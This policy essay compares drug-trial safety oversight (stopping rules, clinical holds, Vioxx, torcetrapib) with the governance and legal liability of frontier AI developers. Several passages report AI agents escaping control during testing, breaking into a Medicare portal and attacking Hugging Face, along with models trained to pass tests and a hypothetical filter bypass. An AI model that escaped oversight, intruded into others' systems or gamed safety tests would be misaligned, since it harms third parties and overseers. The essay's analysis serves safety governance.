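The sponsor can reject the data monitoring committee's recommendation, so the committee has a right to be consulted but no veto. But a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would find it hard to keep the warning private. The FDA recommends that the committee record its reasons in a form the sponsor can share with the ethics committees and the agency, either of which can stop the trial. The FDA can also ask for the committee's records after the trial. No comparable authority backs METR's advice to an AI company.

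### Why the stopping rule has to come first

A committee that looks at the data often will eventually see something alarming by chance. In medical research, scientists commonly call a difference "statistically significant" at the 5% level if one at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good. That works for a single look. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what happens when researchers look several times and stop at the first significant result:

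| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm if each look uses 5% | Threshold per look that brings the total back to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 3 | 11% | 2.21% |
| 4 | 13% | 1.82% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With five looks at the data, the chance of a false alarm nearly triples. Each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. If each look used entirely new patients, the chance would be higher, about 23%. With endless looks, a false alarm becomes certain. Pocock pointed out that an unscrupulous researcher could therefore keep looking until there was a breakthrough to announce.

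Pocock's correction is in the last column. Researchers decide in advance how many times they will look at the data, then use the same stricter threshold each time. His example was a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference was significant at the 5% level, but not at the stricter 1.58%. Pocock called the advantage interesting but inconclusive. Researchers who hadn't accounted for their earlier looks would probably have concluded that the first combination was better.

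Statisticians have since developed other boundaries, and *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* compares three of the best known. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary makes it very hard to stop early. With five looks, it requires a result that chance would produce in about one in 200,000 trials at the first look and about one in 24 at the last. The Haybittle–Peto boundary uses one very strict threshold for all the early looks and leaves the final test almost unchanged. The plan for FIELD, a trial of a cholesterol drug in people with diabetes, included a similar rule. According to *The need for a large-scale trial of fibrate therapy in diabetes*, the trial's committee could look at deaths from heart disease up to five times, with a threshold of 0.3%.

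These rules mostly protect against stopping a trial too soon for a benefit that isn't real. The FDA advises that a committee should usually need less proof to stop for harm. The exception is when the drug also seems to be working, because patients might then accept a side effect, and the committee needs to know how common it is. A stopping boundary is only a guide, and Pocock himself thought the decision to stop would always involve judgment, including about evidence from other trials.

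### Torcetrapib

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, would be a blockbuster. Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. They received either atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin and torcetrapib together. In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) found that after a year on torcetrapib, patients' good cholesterol had risen by 72.1%, as intended, and their bad cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%.

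The monitoring committee also reviewed deaths every month, and heart attacks, strokes and similar events every three months. On 1 December 2006 it saw 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among the other patients, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006).

Pfizer heard early the next morning, a Saturday, and the FDA at 4 p.m. (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2006). By the end of the day, Pfizer had ended the trial and the whole development programme and was asking doctors to tell patients to stop taking the drug (Pfizer, 2006). The head of the trial's steering committee said he was very surprised because he had thought the study was going as expected. Nobody at Pfizer had seen the unblinded data either (Medical Xpress, *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs*, 2007).

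The death figures show why the choice of boundary matters. If the groups were equal in size and the drug made no difference, a gap of 31 or more between the groups, out of 133 deaths, would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. That is just low enough to meet Pocock's threshold for 20 looks, but well above FIELD's 0.3%. A committee that used FIELD's rule for harm as well as benefit might have waited for more deaths before acting. The final analysis by Barter and colleagues put the risk of death 58% higher on torcetrapib, with a range of uncertainty from 14% to 119%.

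Pfizer accepted the committee's advice within a day, even though it had a lot of money at stake and the drug looked good on every result it could see. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on advisers, but Pfizer had few reasons to argue. The committee had counted deaths, which are hard to reinterpret, and AI companies rarely get a warning as clear as a difference in deaths in a randomised comparison they designed themselves.

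### Deadlines and orders to stop

The FDA can learn of a serious side effect during a trial without waiting for a monitoring committee. The sponsor must report the side effect if it isn't in the information already given to the trial's doctors and there is evidence that the drug caused it. The federal rule, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, gives the sponsor 15 calendar days to tell the FDA and all the doctors testing the drug. If the unexpected reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 7 days.

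The 7-day deadline runs from when the sponsor first receives the information, while the 15-day deadline runs from when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies. If a sponsor hears on 1 March that a trial patient has died of sudden liver failure, which is rare and often caused by drugs, it must tell the FDA by 8 March. If the patient survived and was never in immediate danger, and the sponsor took until 20 March to conclude that the case qualified, it would have until 4 April. The rule requires a prompt review, but a sponsor that reviews slowly can still gain a couple of weeks.

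AI regulators should copy the 7-day reporting deadline used in drug safety. If that deadline had started when OpenAI documented the Medicare portal break-in, it would have expired by 19 August, about three weeks before the company wrote to the Australian agency.

Two other parts of the rule would suit AI. Sponsors must report worrying findings from laboratory and animal tests, even when someone else did the work, so they can't wait for a patient to be hurt. A report also doesn't count as an admission that the drug caused the harm, and AI developers might report sooner if they had the same protection.

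If the FDA thinks a trial is too dangerous, it can impose a clinical hold. The sponsor then can't enrol or treat new patients, and those already in the trial normally come off the drug unless stopping would be worse for them. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists grounds such as an unreasonable risk of injury and unqualified investigators. It also lists having too little information to judge the risk, so the agency doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous.

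The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, usually orders a clinical hold, and can do so by phone. Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, officials first try to resolve the problem with the sponsor. They must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to review the answer, and the trial can't resume until the agency allows it. A sponsor that disagrees can appeal through the agency's dispute process. If a hold isn't enough, the FDA can end the sponsor's permission to test the drug, normally after giving the sponsor a chance to respond.

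Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), what officials tell a sponsor about its trials is only advice unless it comes with a hold order. American AI developers, by contrast, had to guess in June 2026 whether a voluntary review was really a condition of release. After a hold, a trial can restart only if a named official outside the company agrees, but OpenAI resumed training in October without saying who had approved it.

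### Advisers whom the FDA can ignore

Before deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote. It doesn't have to follow the vote, but it usually does. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's decisions matched 88% of them. The agency approved drugs after 97% of favourable votes and 33% of unfavourable ones.

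An earlier paper by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), covering 2008 to 2015, gives a different impression. It found that the FDA disagreed with its committees 22% of the time and was stricter than they were in three-quarters of those cases. The two papers' results probably differ partly because they counted different questions and outcomes, and because a drug that the FDA first refuses can win approval later with better data. Neither paper shows whether the FDA or its advisers were right. If a regulator always followed its advisers, they would in effect be making the decisions, but it should be able to explain why when it overrules them.

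The FDA had trouble doing that with aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials after an early analysis suggested that they were unlikely to succeed. When later data were included, patients on the higher dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial, with the same design, showed no benefit.

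On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked its advisers whether the successful trial alone was strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. None said yes when asked whether it was reasonable, given everything else, to treat that trial as the main evidence. The FDA's own statistical reviewers had also objected.

The FDA approved aducanumab the following June because the drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Officials had told the advisory committee in November that they were not using amyloid in this way, so the committee never voted on that argument. Three members resigned after the approval. In December 2022, a congressional staff report called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and criticised how closely the agency had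 worked with Biogen.

There are reasons to defend the FDA's decision. Patients had very few options, and a similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial and received full approval. But Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, restricted payment for aducanumab, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

If a decision-maker adopts a new argument after the advisers have rejected the old one, the case should go back to them, even if the FDA was right about amyloid. The same problem could arise at an AI company if reviewers rejected the claim that a filter works and executives then launched the model because rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic sends the argument about rivals to its board if that argument plays a major role in the decision. This is better than how the FDA treated its advisers in 2021.

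### Vioxx and the years after approval

Trials before approval are too small and short to reveal every danger. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR with 8,076 arthritis patients to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues reported in November 2000 that it was, but that 0.4% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen.

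VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. In September 2001, the FDA sent the company a warning letter for playing down the heart findings in its marketing. The warning on the label changed only in April 2002, after long negotiations, because the FDA did not yet have the power to order new wording.

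A different trial, APPROVe, settled the matter. It compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. In September 2004, its outside safety monitors recommended stopping the trial. Merck withdrew the drug from sale on 30 September, about four and a half years after it first saw the VIGOR results. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose drug doses, points out that animal studies and short human trials had been reassuring.

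Whether Merck and the FDA should have acted sooner depends partly on how to account for repeated looks at the data. Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the trials in the order they appeared and found that by the end of 2000, patients on Vioxx already had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack. If Vioxx had no effect on that risk, a result that strong would occur by chance 1% of the time. Pocock's rule would allow a trial with ten looks to stop at that level. Merck disputed the analysis, and choosing the right trials to combine was easier in 2004 than it would have been in 2000. Even in February 2005, an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market.

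Nobody had the job of resolving the uncertainty, so it is a poor excuse for the delay. Each trial's monitors watched their own patients, and no independent group tracked heart attacks across all the trials against a threshold agreed in advance. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance suggests committees that cover a whole development programme. Such a committee could have done this for Vioxx. Merck had a plausible harmless explanation, and the drug was very profitable. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order further studies and safety changes to labels.

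AI developers have the same gap between tests. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff dealt with each warning separately. A small group that saw all the warnings and had a rule to stop testing after the third would probably have acted in time.

The European Union makes one person responsible for putting such warnings together. A company that sells medicines there must have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for side effects after they go on sale. This person must live and work in the EU, and sets up and maintains the company's safety monitoring. Regulators have their contact details and must be able to reach them or a deputy at any hour. Under EU guidance, they need enough authority to influence how the company monitors safety, but the company pays them and its managers can disagree with them.

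The United States has no equivalent post, although drug executives there can face criminal charges and shareholders of the cancer-drug maker Clovis sued its directors. The European role would be useful at an AI company even without the power to stop a release. It would have given Services Australia somebody to call, and OpenAI somebody responsible for calling the agency first. It wouldn't replace an accountable executive like those at airlines, because the person in the role doesn't control the budget.

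### Approving AI like a drug

People have been proposing an FDA for AI for about a decade. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for an agency that could keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked the US Senate for a safety review like the FDA's before companies released AI systems widely. Later that year, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop set out a fuller plan in *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They wanted developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to prove to a regulator that the models were safe, at several points in development and after release. Industry fees would help fund the regulator.

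The main attraction of drug-style approval for AI is that the company would have to prove its model is safe. Most AI laws let a developer release a model unless someone finds a breach, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug without convincing trials. A regulator that can refuse approval also gets much better evidence, because companies know what they must submit.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the FDA's approval process would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define when developers keep changing a model and customers add tools to it. Nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms. Risks can spread from one system to others, and several companies may share the work of building and running a single system. Carpenter and Ezell thought that better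 tests and experience with other rules might later make approval workable.

The torcetrapib trial shows how much the drug system relies on conditions that AI lacks. Every patient in the treatment group took the same compound, researchers could assign patients at random, and the monitors could count deaths. A language model may change several times in the months such a trial takes. It may also harm people who never used it, and assigning users at random wouldn't reveal that harm. A trial with 15,000 people would almost certainly miss a danger that arises once in ten million conversations.

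Researchers can still use randomised trials to answer narrower questions about AI. For example, they can give half of a group of science graduates access to a model and see whether it helps them with harmless laboratory work that resembles a dangerous procedure. But newer models can arrive before the results do, as Anthropic found with its own laboratory trial.

Delay is also a stronger objection for AI than for drugs. A medicine can earn money for years after approval, while a developer earns back much of a model's cost in a few months, as Hyperdimensional argued about the American reviews. But this objection applies mostly to reviews that take years. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a 30-day wait like the one before a drug trial would have added three days.

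Fixed stopping rules transfer from drugs to AI much better than trials do. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a safety test by luck, its chance rises to 41% when staff can run the test five times and report the best result. The developer should therefore write down in advance how many times it will run each test, which result counts and what happens if the model fails, and then report every run. Medical journals already expect something similar. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks researchers to explain any early looks at the data and their rules for stopping.

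The practice of sealing trial data would need more adaptation for AI. A drug company can leave its data sealed for two years because the compound won't change. An AI developer needs test results to repair its model, but engineers might then train the model to pass the tests without making it safer. An outside committee could keep some tests secret and tell the company only whether the model passed. Each result would still reveal a little about the tests, so the charter would have to limit the number of attempts, just as drug trials limit the number of interim analyses.

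For the most dangerous models, such a committee could start work before a training run and send its recommendations to the board and a government agency on the same day. The company could still reject the advice, as a drug sponsor can, but the agency would know and could order a hold. In the United States, an agency would first need to be granted that power over AI.

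## Who is accountable when an approved system does harm

When an approved system does harm, the people involved in approving it can usually explain why someone else is to blame. The testers reported what they found, the executives trusted the testers, the directors trusted the executives, and the outside reviewer only gave advice. These accounts may all be true, and a court must still decide which of these people, if any, broke the law. The answer depends heavily on who is suing.

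### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands".

Thompson wanted to judge each official separately, by asking whether they contributed to the harm and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. Ignorance doesn't excuse an official who should have found out. He was also wary of the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, since everyone involved could use it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no way to prevent the harm, and blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the person who objected the same as the person who pushed the decision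 through.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. No single person's mistake explained the accidents. She suggested making companies pay for harm from defective consumer software even if nobody could prove who was at fault.

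Thompson's two excuses, ignorance and lack of power, are a useful test of an escalation rule. A director who was only notified of a release can't plead ignorance, but she can say she had no power to stop it. If the release needed her approval and she had the full evidence, she has neither excuse. Adding a reviewer with no power gives everyone else a new excuse, that another expert saw no problem.

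Escalation makes it clear who is to blame if the final decision rests with a person or small group that had the evidence and the power to refuse. If five groups each read a summary and the release didn't require any particular person's consent, escalation spreads the blame among them. OpenAI didn't name the people who approved the release of Astra, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

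In a 2014 article, Thompson added that people can be responsible for designing a process that was likely to fail. At an AI company, that could include whoever wrote an escalation rule that a team could easily skip.

### Why directors rarely pay

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe the company. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors were informed and acted in good faith, and won't replace the directors' judgment with their own. Most large companies' charters also bar shareholders from collecting damages from directors for carelessness. Directors who study the virus tests and approve the launch will almost never be liable to shareholders for that decision alone, however badly it turns out.

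Shareholders therefore often argue that directors failed to oversee the company. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Under the modern test, as set out in Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026), directors may be liable if they utterly failed to create any reporting system, or created one and consciously failed to monitor it. Shareholders must also show bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness, but if shareholders prove it, the charter doesn't protect the directors.

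*Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that the judge in the 1996 case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Procedure makes it harder still. Because the claim belongs to the company, shareholders must first ask the board to sue its own members or show why asking would be pointless. According to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025), they have to draft the complaint from company records obtained through a formal inspection request. In 2025 Delaware narrowed these inspections, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and the materials that directors received, so the complaint may lack informal evidence such as a tester's angry email to her manager.

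If shareholders win, the directors or their insurers pay the company. The people whom the product hurt get nothing from the suit.

### Ice cream, cancer drugs and aircraft

From 2019, Delaware courts let several of these claims proceed when the danger was central to the company's business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of positive listeria tests, but the board had no food safety committee and no process for management to report to it on food safety, and its minutes recorded no discussion of the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for such a company and let the claim proceed.

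Clovis Oncology was developing a lung cancer drug, and under the rules of its trial a tumour counted as having responded only if a later scan confirmed it. Management announced a response rate of about 60%, roughly double the confirmed rate. The directors had received reports, and shareholders alleged that they had seen enough to notice the problem but had done nothing. In 2019 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears such suits first, let the claim proceed. The directors of an AI company might be in a similar position if they knew that executives had run a safety test five times and published only the best result.

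In 2021 the same court allowed a suit over the 737 MAX crashes. At the time of the crashes, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly discuss the subject. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, one of the largest of its kind.

After the crashes but before that ruling, Boeing's board created a safety committee. The company also expanded its reports to the board. When shareholders sued again over the panel that blew out in January 2024, Justice Morgan Zurn, who had allowed the earlier suit, dismissed the new one. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, the shareholders had filled 95 pages with routine reports to the board, which they treated as warnings. Zurn thought the reports showed directors doing their job. The board had also agreed to slow production to protect quality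 and safety. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) says that a claim based on a warning can succeed only if the warning clearly signals illegality or impending damage to the company, directors consciously ignore it, and it relates closely to the harm that follows.

In *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, Yim, Cohen and Weiden, partners at a corporate law firm, read the ruling as narrowing this liability. The evidence is more mixed than their title suggests. In January 2026 another Delaware judge let shareholders proceed with claims that directors and officers of the property company eXp World Holdings had ignored reports of sexual assault. Reports of particular assaults are much more specific than a general warning about inexperienced factory workers, so the two rulings don't necessarily conflict.

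### Directors of AI companies

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Alphabet shareholders have since sued the company's board in a California federal court, but the dispute is about copyright and voiceprints, not dangerous AI abilities, according to Eslinger (2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

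A developer that sells little except AI models resembles Blue Bell more than Alphabet. Its directors would be taking a serious legal risk if they had no way of hearing about dangerous test results. If a committee meets, asks questions and records the answers, its members are probably safe from liability even if a model they approved later kills people. That is a low standard, but the Boeing ruling at least lets directors ask management for more safety reports without much fear that the reports alone will count against them.

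Directors have less protection when the company breaks a clear legal duty. According to Mondaq, their discretion over business risks does not extend to disobeying the law. California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a board that knowingly approved a launch in breach of the company's framework could not defend the decision as a business judgment.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public purpose. This duty protects a board that gives up revenue to delay a model's release. But under Delaware law, the directors owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person would benefit from the company's mission, so a victim can't sue them for weighing that mission badly.

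Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. When OpenAI restructured, a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. OpenAI's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, but the attorneys general who demanded that condition are more likely than investors to enforce it.

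### What executives answer for

In January 2023, in a McDonald's case, a Delaware judge held that officers owe a duty of oversight too. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. The duty normally covers an officer's own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company. Officers must gather information about that area and pass serious warnings to their superiors or the board. Shareholders still have to show bad faith. The judge found that the complaint supported an inference that Fairhurst had acted in bad faith, so he refused to dismiss the claim for lack of it. Two months later he dismissed the claims against the directors, which left the decision to sue Fairhurst with the board and ended the shareholders' case.

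The duty to pass on warnings matters especially at AI developers, because their directors can't run the tests themselves. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, shareholders in the eXp case accused the chief executive of knowingly concealing reports. An executive who hides a test result from the board faces much greater legal risk than a director who fails to ask about it.

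Victims can also sue executives who personally took part in causing the harm. Tech Justice Law's (2025) complaint for a ChatGPT user blames each OpenAI entity separately and accuses Altman of personally choosing a rushed release over users' safety. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) also names Altman. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). These suits concern conversations with ChatGPT rather than escaped agents, and the complaints don't prove that Altman did anything wrong.

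Criminal law is stricter in a few industries. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, who was prosecuted after rats got into food at a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left sanitation to subordinates. He knew of earlier problems at another warehouse, but prosecutors only had to prove that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the problem and that he failed to do so. They didn't have to prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. A defendant can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

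Park was fined $250, but in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives who had pleaded guilty under the same doctrine after a salmonella outbreak.

Prosecutors can't simply apply the Park doctrine to AI, because it depends on an underlying offence that doesn't require a guilty mind, such as selling contaminated food. California and New York punish breaches of their frontier AI laws with civil penalties, so prosecutors can't use the doctrine against an executive for breaching those laws.

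### When a reviewer owes the public anything

An auditor normally owes a duty of care to the client. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money after relying on audited accounts that made a failing rubber importer look healthy. New York's highest court refused to hold the auditors liable to the lender for ordinary carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Auditors could still be liable for fraud, which included claiming to know something they had no real basis for believing.

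Many American courts now let a few outsiders sue an auditor, usually people the auditor knew would rely on the report. In 1992 California's Supreme Court ruled that only clients could sue for ordinary negligence, but that the report's intended users could sue over careless misstatements.

Those cases concerned lost money, and courts are more willing to help people who suffer physical injury. Someone who takes on a safety task for a company can be liable to strangers if careless work makes the danger worse or if people rely on that work. In 1969 a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. A reviewer of AI systems that publicly vouched for a filter it had barely tested might face a similar claim.

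A reviewer that reports its doubts to the company and has no power over the release faces much less legal risk. Courts have good reason to protect such a reviewer, because METR and similar groups are small and one large judgment could close them. But a reviewer that risks nothing can approve whatever its client sends. A sensible compromise would make reviewers liable for false claims about what they checked, but not for missing a danger that competent people could miss.

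### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies the state may identify later. The state hasn't named any director or executive.

California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, alleging that the company misled the public about how safely it tested models and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems. The state also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

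OpenAI has itself published that its agents attacked Hugging Face, that its staff noticed earlier warnings, and that the tests resumed after a serious internal break-in. The dispute is about what OpenAI knew and whether its conduct was unlawful. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous, broke its internal policies and gave misleading assurances. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

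California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

The state also writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that it traced the attack to its own agents and then told Hugging Face. Both accounts can be true if the state means Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July. Otherwise, the court will have to determine the order of events, which will help show whether OpenAI's own monitoring worked.

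OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. His first point is close to the excuse that someone else would have done the same. It may help show that OpenAI was no worse than its rivals, but American courts have long accepted in negligence cases that a whole industry can be careless.

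The state is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement to a customer separately. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

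California has sued both the company and the Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to supervise safety. Not For Private Gain calls the Hugging Face attack the most significant test of that arrangement so far. The lawsuit could reveal what the Safety and Security Committee knew before the attack, a question the outside inquiry couldn't examine.

Four civil society groups filed a broader suit four days earlier against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites a share-sale filing in which Anthropic wrote that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, victims would go mostly unpaid even after a court held the developer fully liable. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute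 for stopping the release of a system that could cause such an incident.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency publicly confirmed the inquiry at the end of September. Two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and plans to subpoena other organisations later.

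A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not announced any charges. But the FTC can pursue individuals as well as companies. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery service Drizly, it imposed an order in 2023 that also bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If he moves to a senior job at another company that collects many people's data, he must set up a security programme there. A similar order would be much harder for an AI executive to treat as a business expense than a fine the company pays.

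### An invented case

Suppose a Delaware corporation in California publishes a framework that requires its safety committee to see the full test results and approve each launch. On 4 May, testers report that they got past the virus filter twice in a month. In slides for the committee, the safety chief mentions one breach and describes it as "since repaired". The committee approves the launch on 10 May after a 20-minute discussion, and the model goes on sale two days later.

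An outside reviewer, who received the full test report on 10 May, writes to the chief executive on 1 June that the other breach still works. The chief executive asks a team to look into it, but doesn't restrict the model or tell the committee. On 20 June someone uses the breach to get help making a virus, and 12 people die.

| Party | Is liability likely? | Record that matters most |
|---|---|---|
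| Company | Yes for breaking its framework; quite possibly to the families | The framework, the test report and the attacker's conversations |
| Chief executive | More than for anyone else in the company | The reviewer's letter and what she did in the next 19 days |
| Safety chief | Depends on why the slides left out a breach | Earlier drafts of the slides |
| Committee members | Probably not | Minutes and the slides they received |
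| Testers | Very unlikely | Their report of 4 May |
| Outside reviewer | Probably not | The contract and any public statement about the filter |

The families would argue that the company was negligent or sold a defective product, although courts are still working out how product law applies to AI models. The company would reply that the attacker's crime caused the deaths. This reply is weak, because the company's own testers had shown that someone could misuse the model in exactly this way. A better defence would be that a rival's model would have given the attacker the same help. The company would then be using marginal risk to dispute causation, and the attacker's conversations would show how much its model contributed.

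The committee members were careless to spend so little time on the decision. But Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, and carelessness isn't bad faith. If the minutes show that a director asked whether there had been other breaches and the safety chief said no, the directors would be even better protected and the safety chief would be in serious trouble. If the reviewer had sent the letter to the committee and its members had done nothing for 19 days, the case against them would be more like Clovis.

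The safety chief's accountability depends on intent, because he may have removed a breach from the slide to win approval, or an assistant may have shortened the slide without understanding what it meant. The chief executive's accountability depends on whether she knowingly left a dangerous product on sale. The warning came too late to stop the launch, but there was still time to restrict the model.

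The reviewer was slow but right, and nobody relied on its approval. That would have been different if it had announced on 12 May that the filter worked. Since the hypothetical company has committed no offence of the kind in *Park*, prosecutors would need to prove a crime such as manslaughter against a particular person.

If the committee had instead seen both breaches and approved the launch anyway, its members would probably still win in court, because their decision would have been informed, however bad. Courts are better at holding executives accountable for hiding warnings than directors for knowingly accepting a danger. A company that wants directors to answer for their judgment has to arrange that itself, for example by publishing how each one voted.

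A change after approval would complicate the case further. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach warns that directors may have to answer for a system that no longer does what it did when they reviewed it. If engineers had loosened the filter on 20 May, the committee could say that it never approved the model the attacker used. Erpenbach suggests recording at each review whether the system still has the role that the board approved.

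The formal board papers would show only that a committee received and discussed a report. Shareholders limited to those papers might never find the testers' original report, while a state with subpoena powers probably would. A company should therefore keep the full report, every draft of the summary, a record of when each person received it, and any objections, so that people who did their job can prove it and those who didn't can be identified.

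### The case for naming one executive

Airlines must name an accountable executive who controls the money and staff needed for safety. British banks have had a similar system since 2016. They give regulators a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Five years later, a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620. He hadn't done enough to check a supplier's assurance that the system was ready before relying on it. An executive at an AI company is in much the same position if they approve a release because they read in a summary that the safeguards work.

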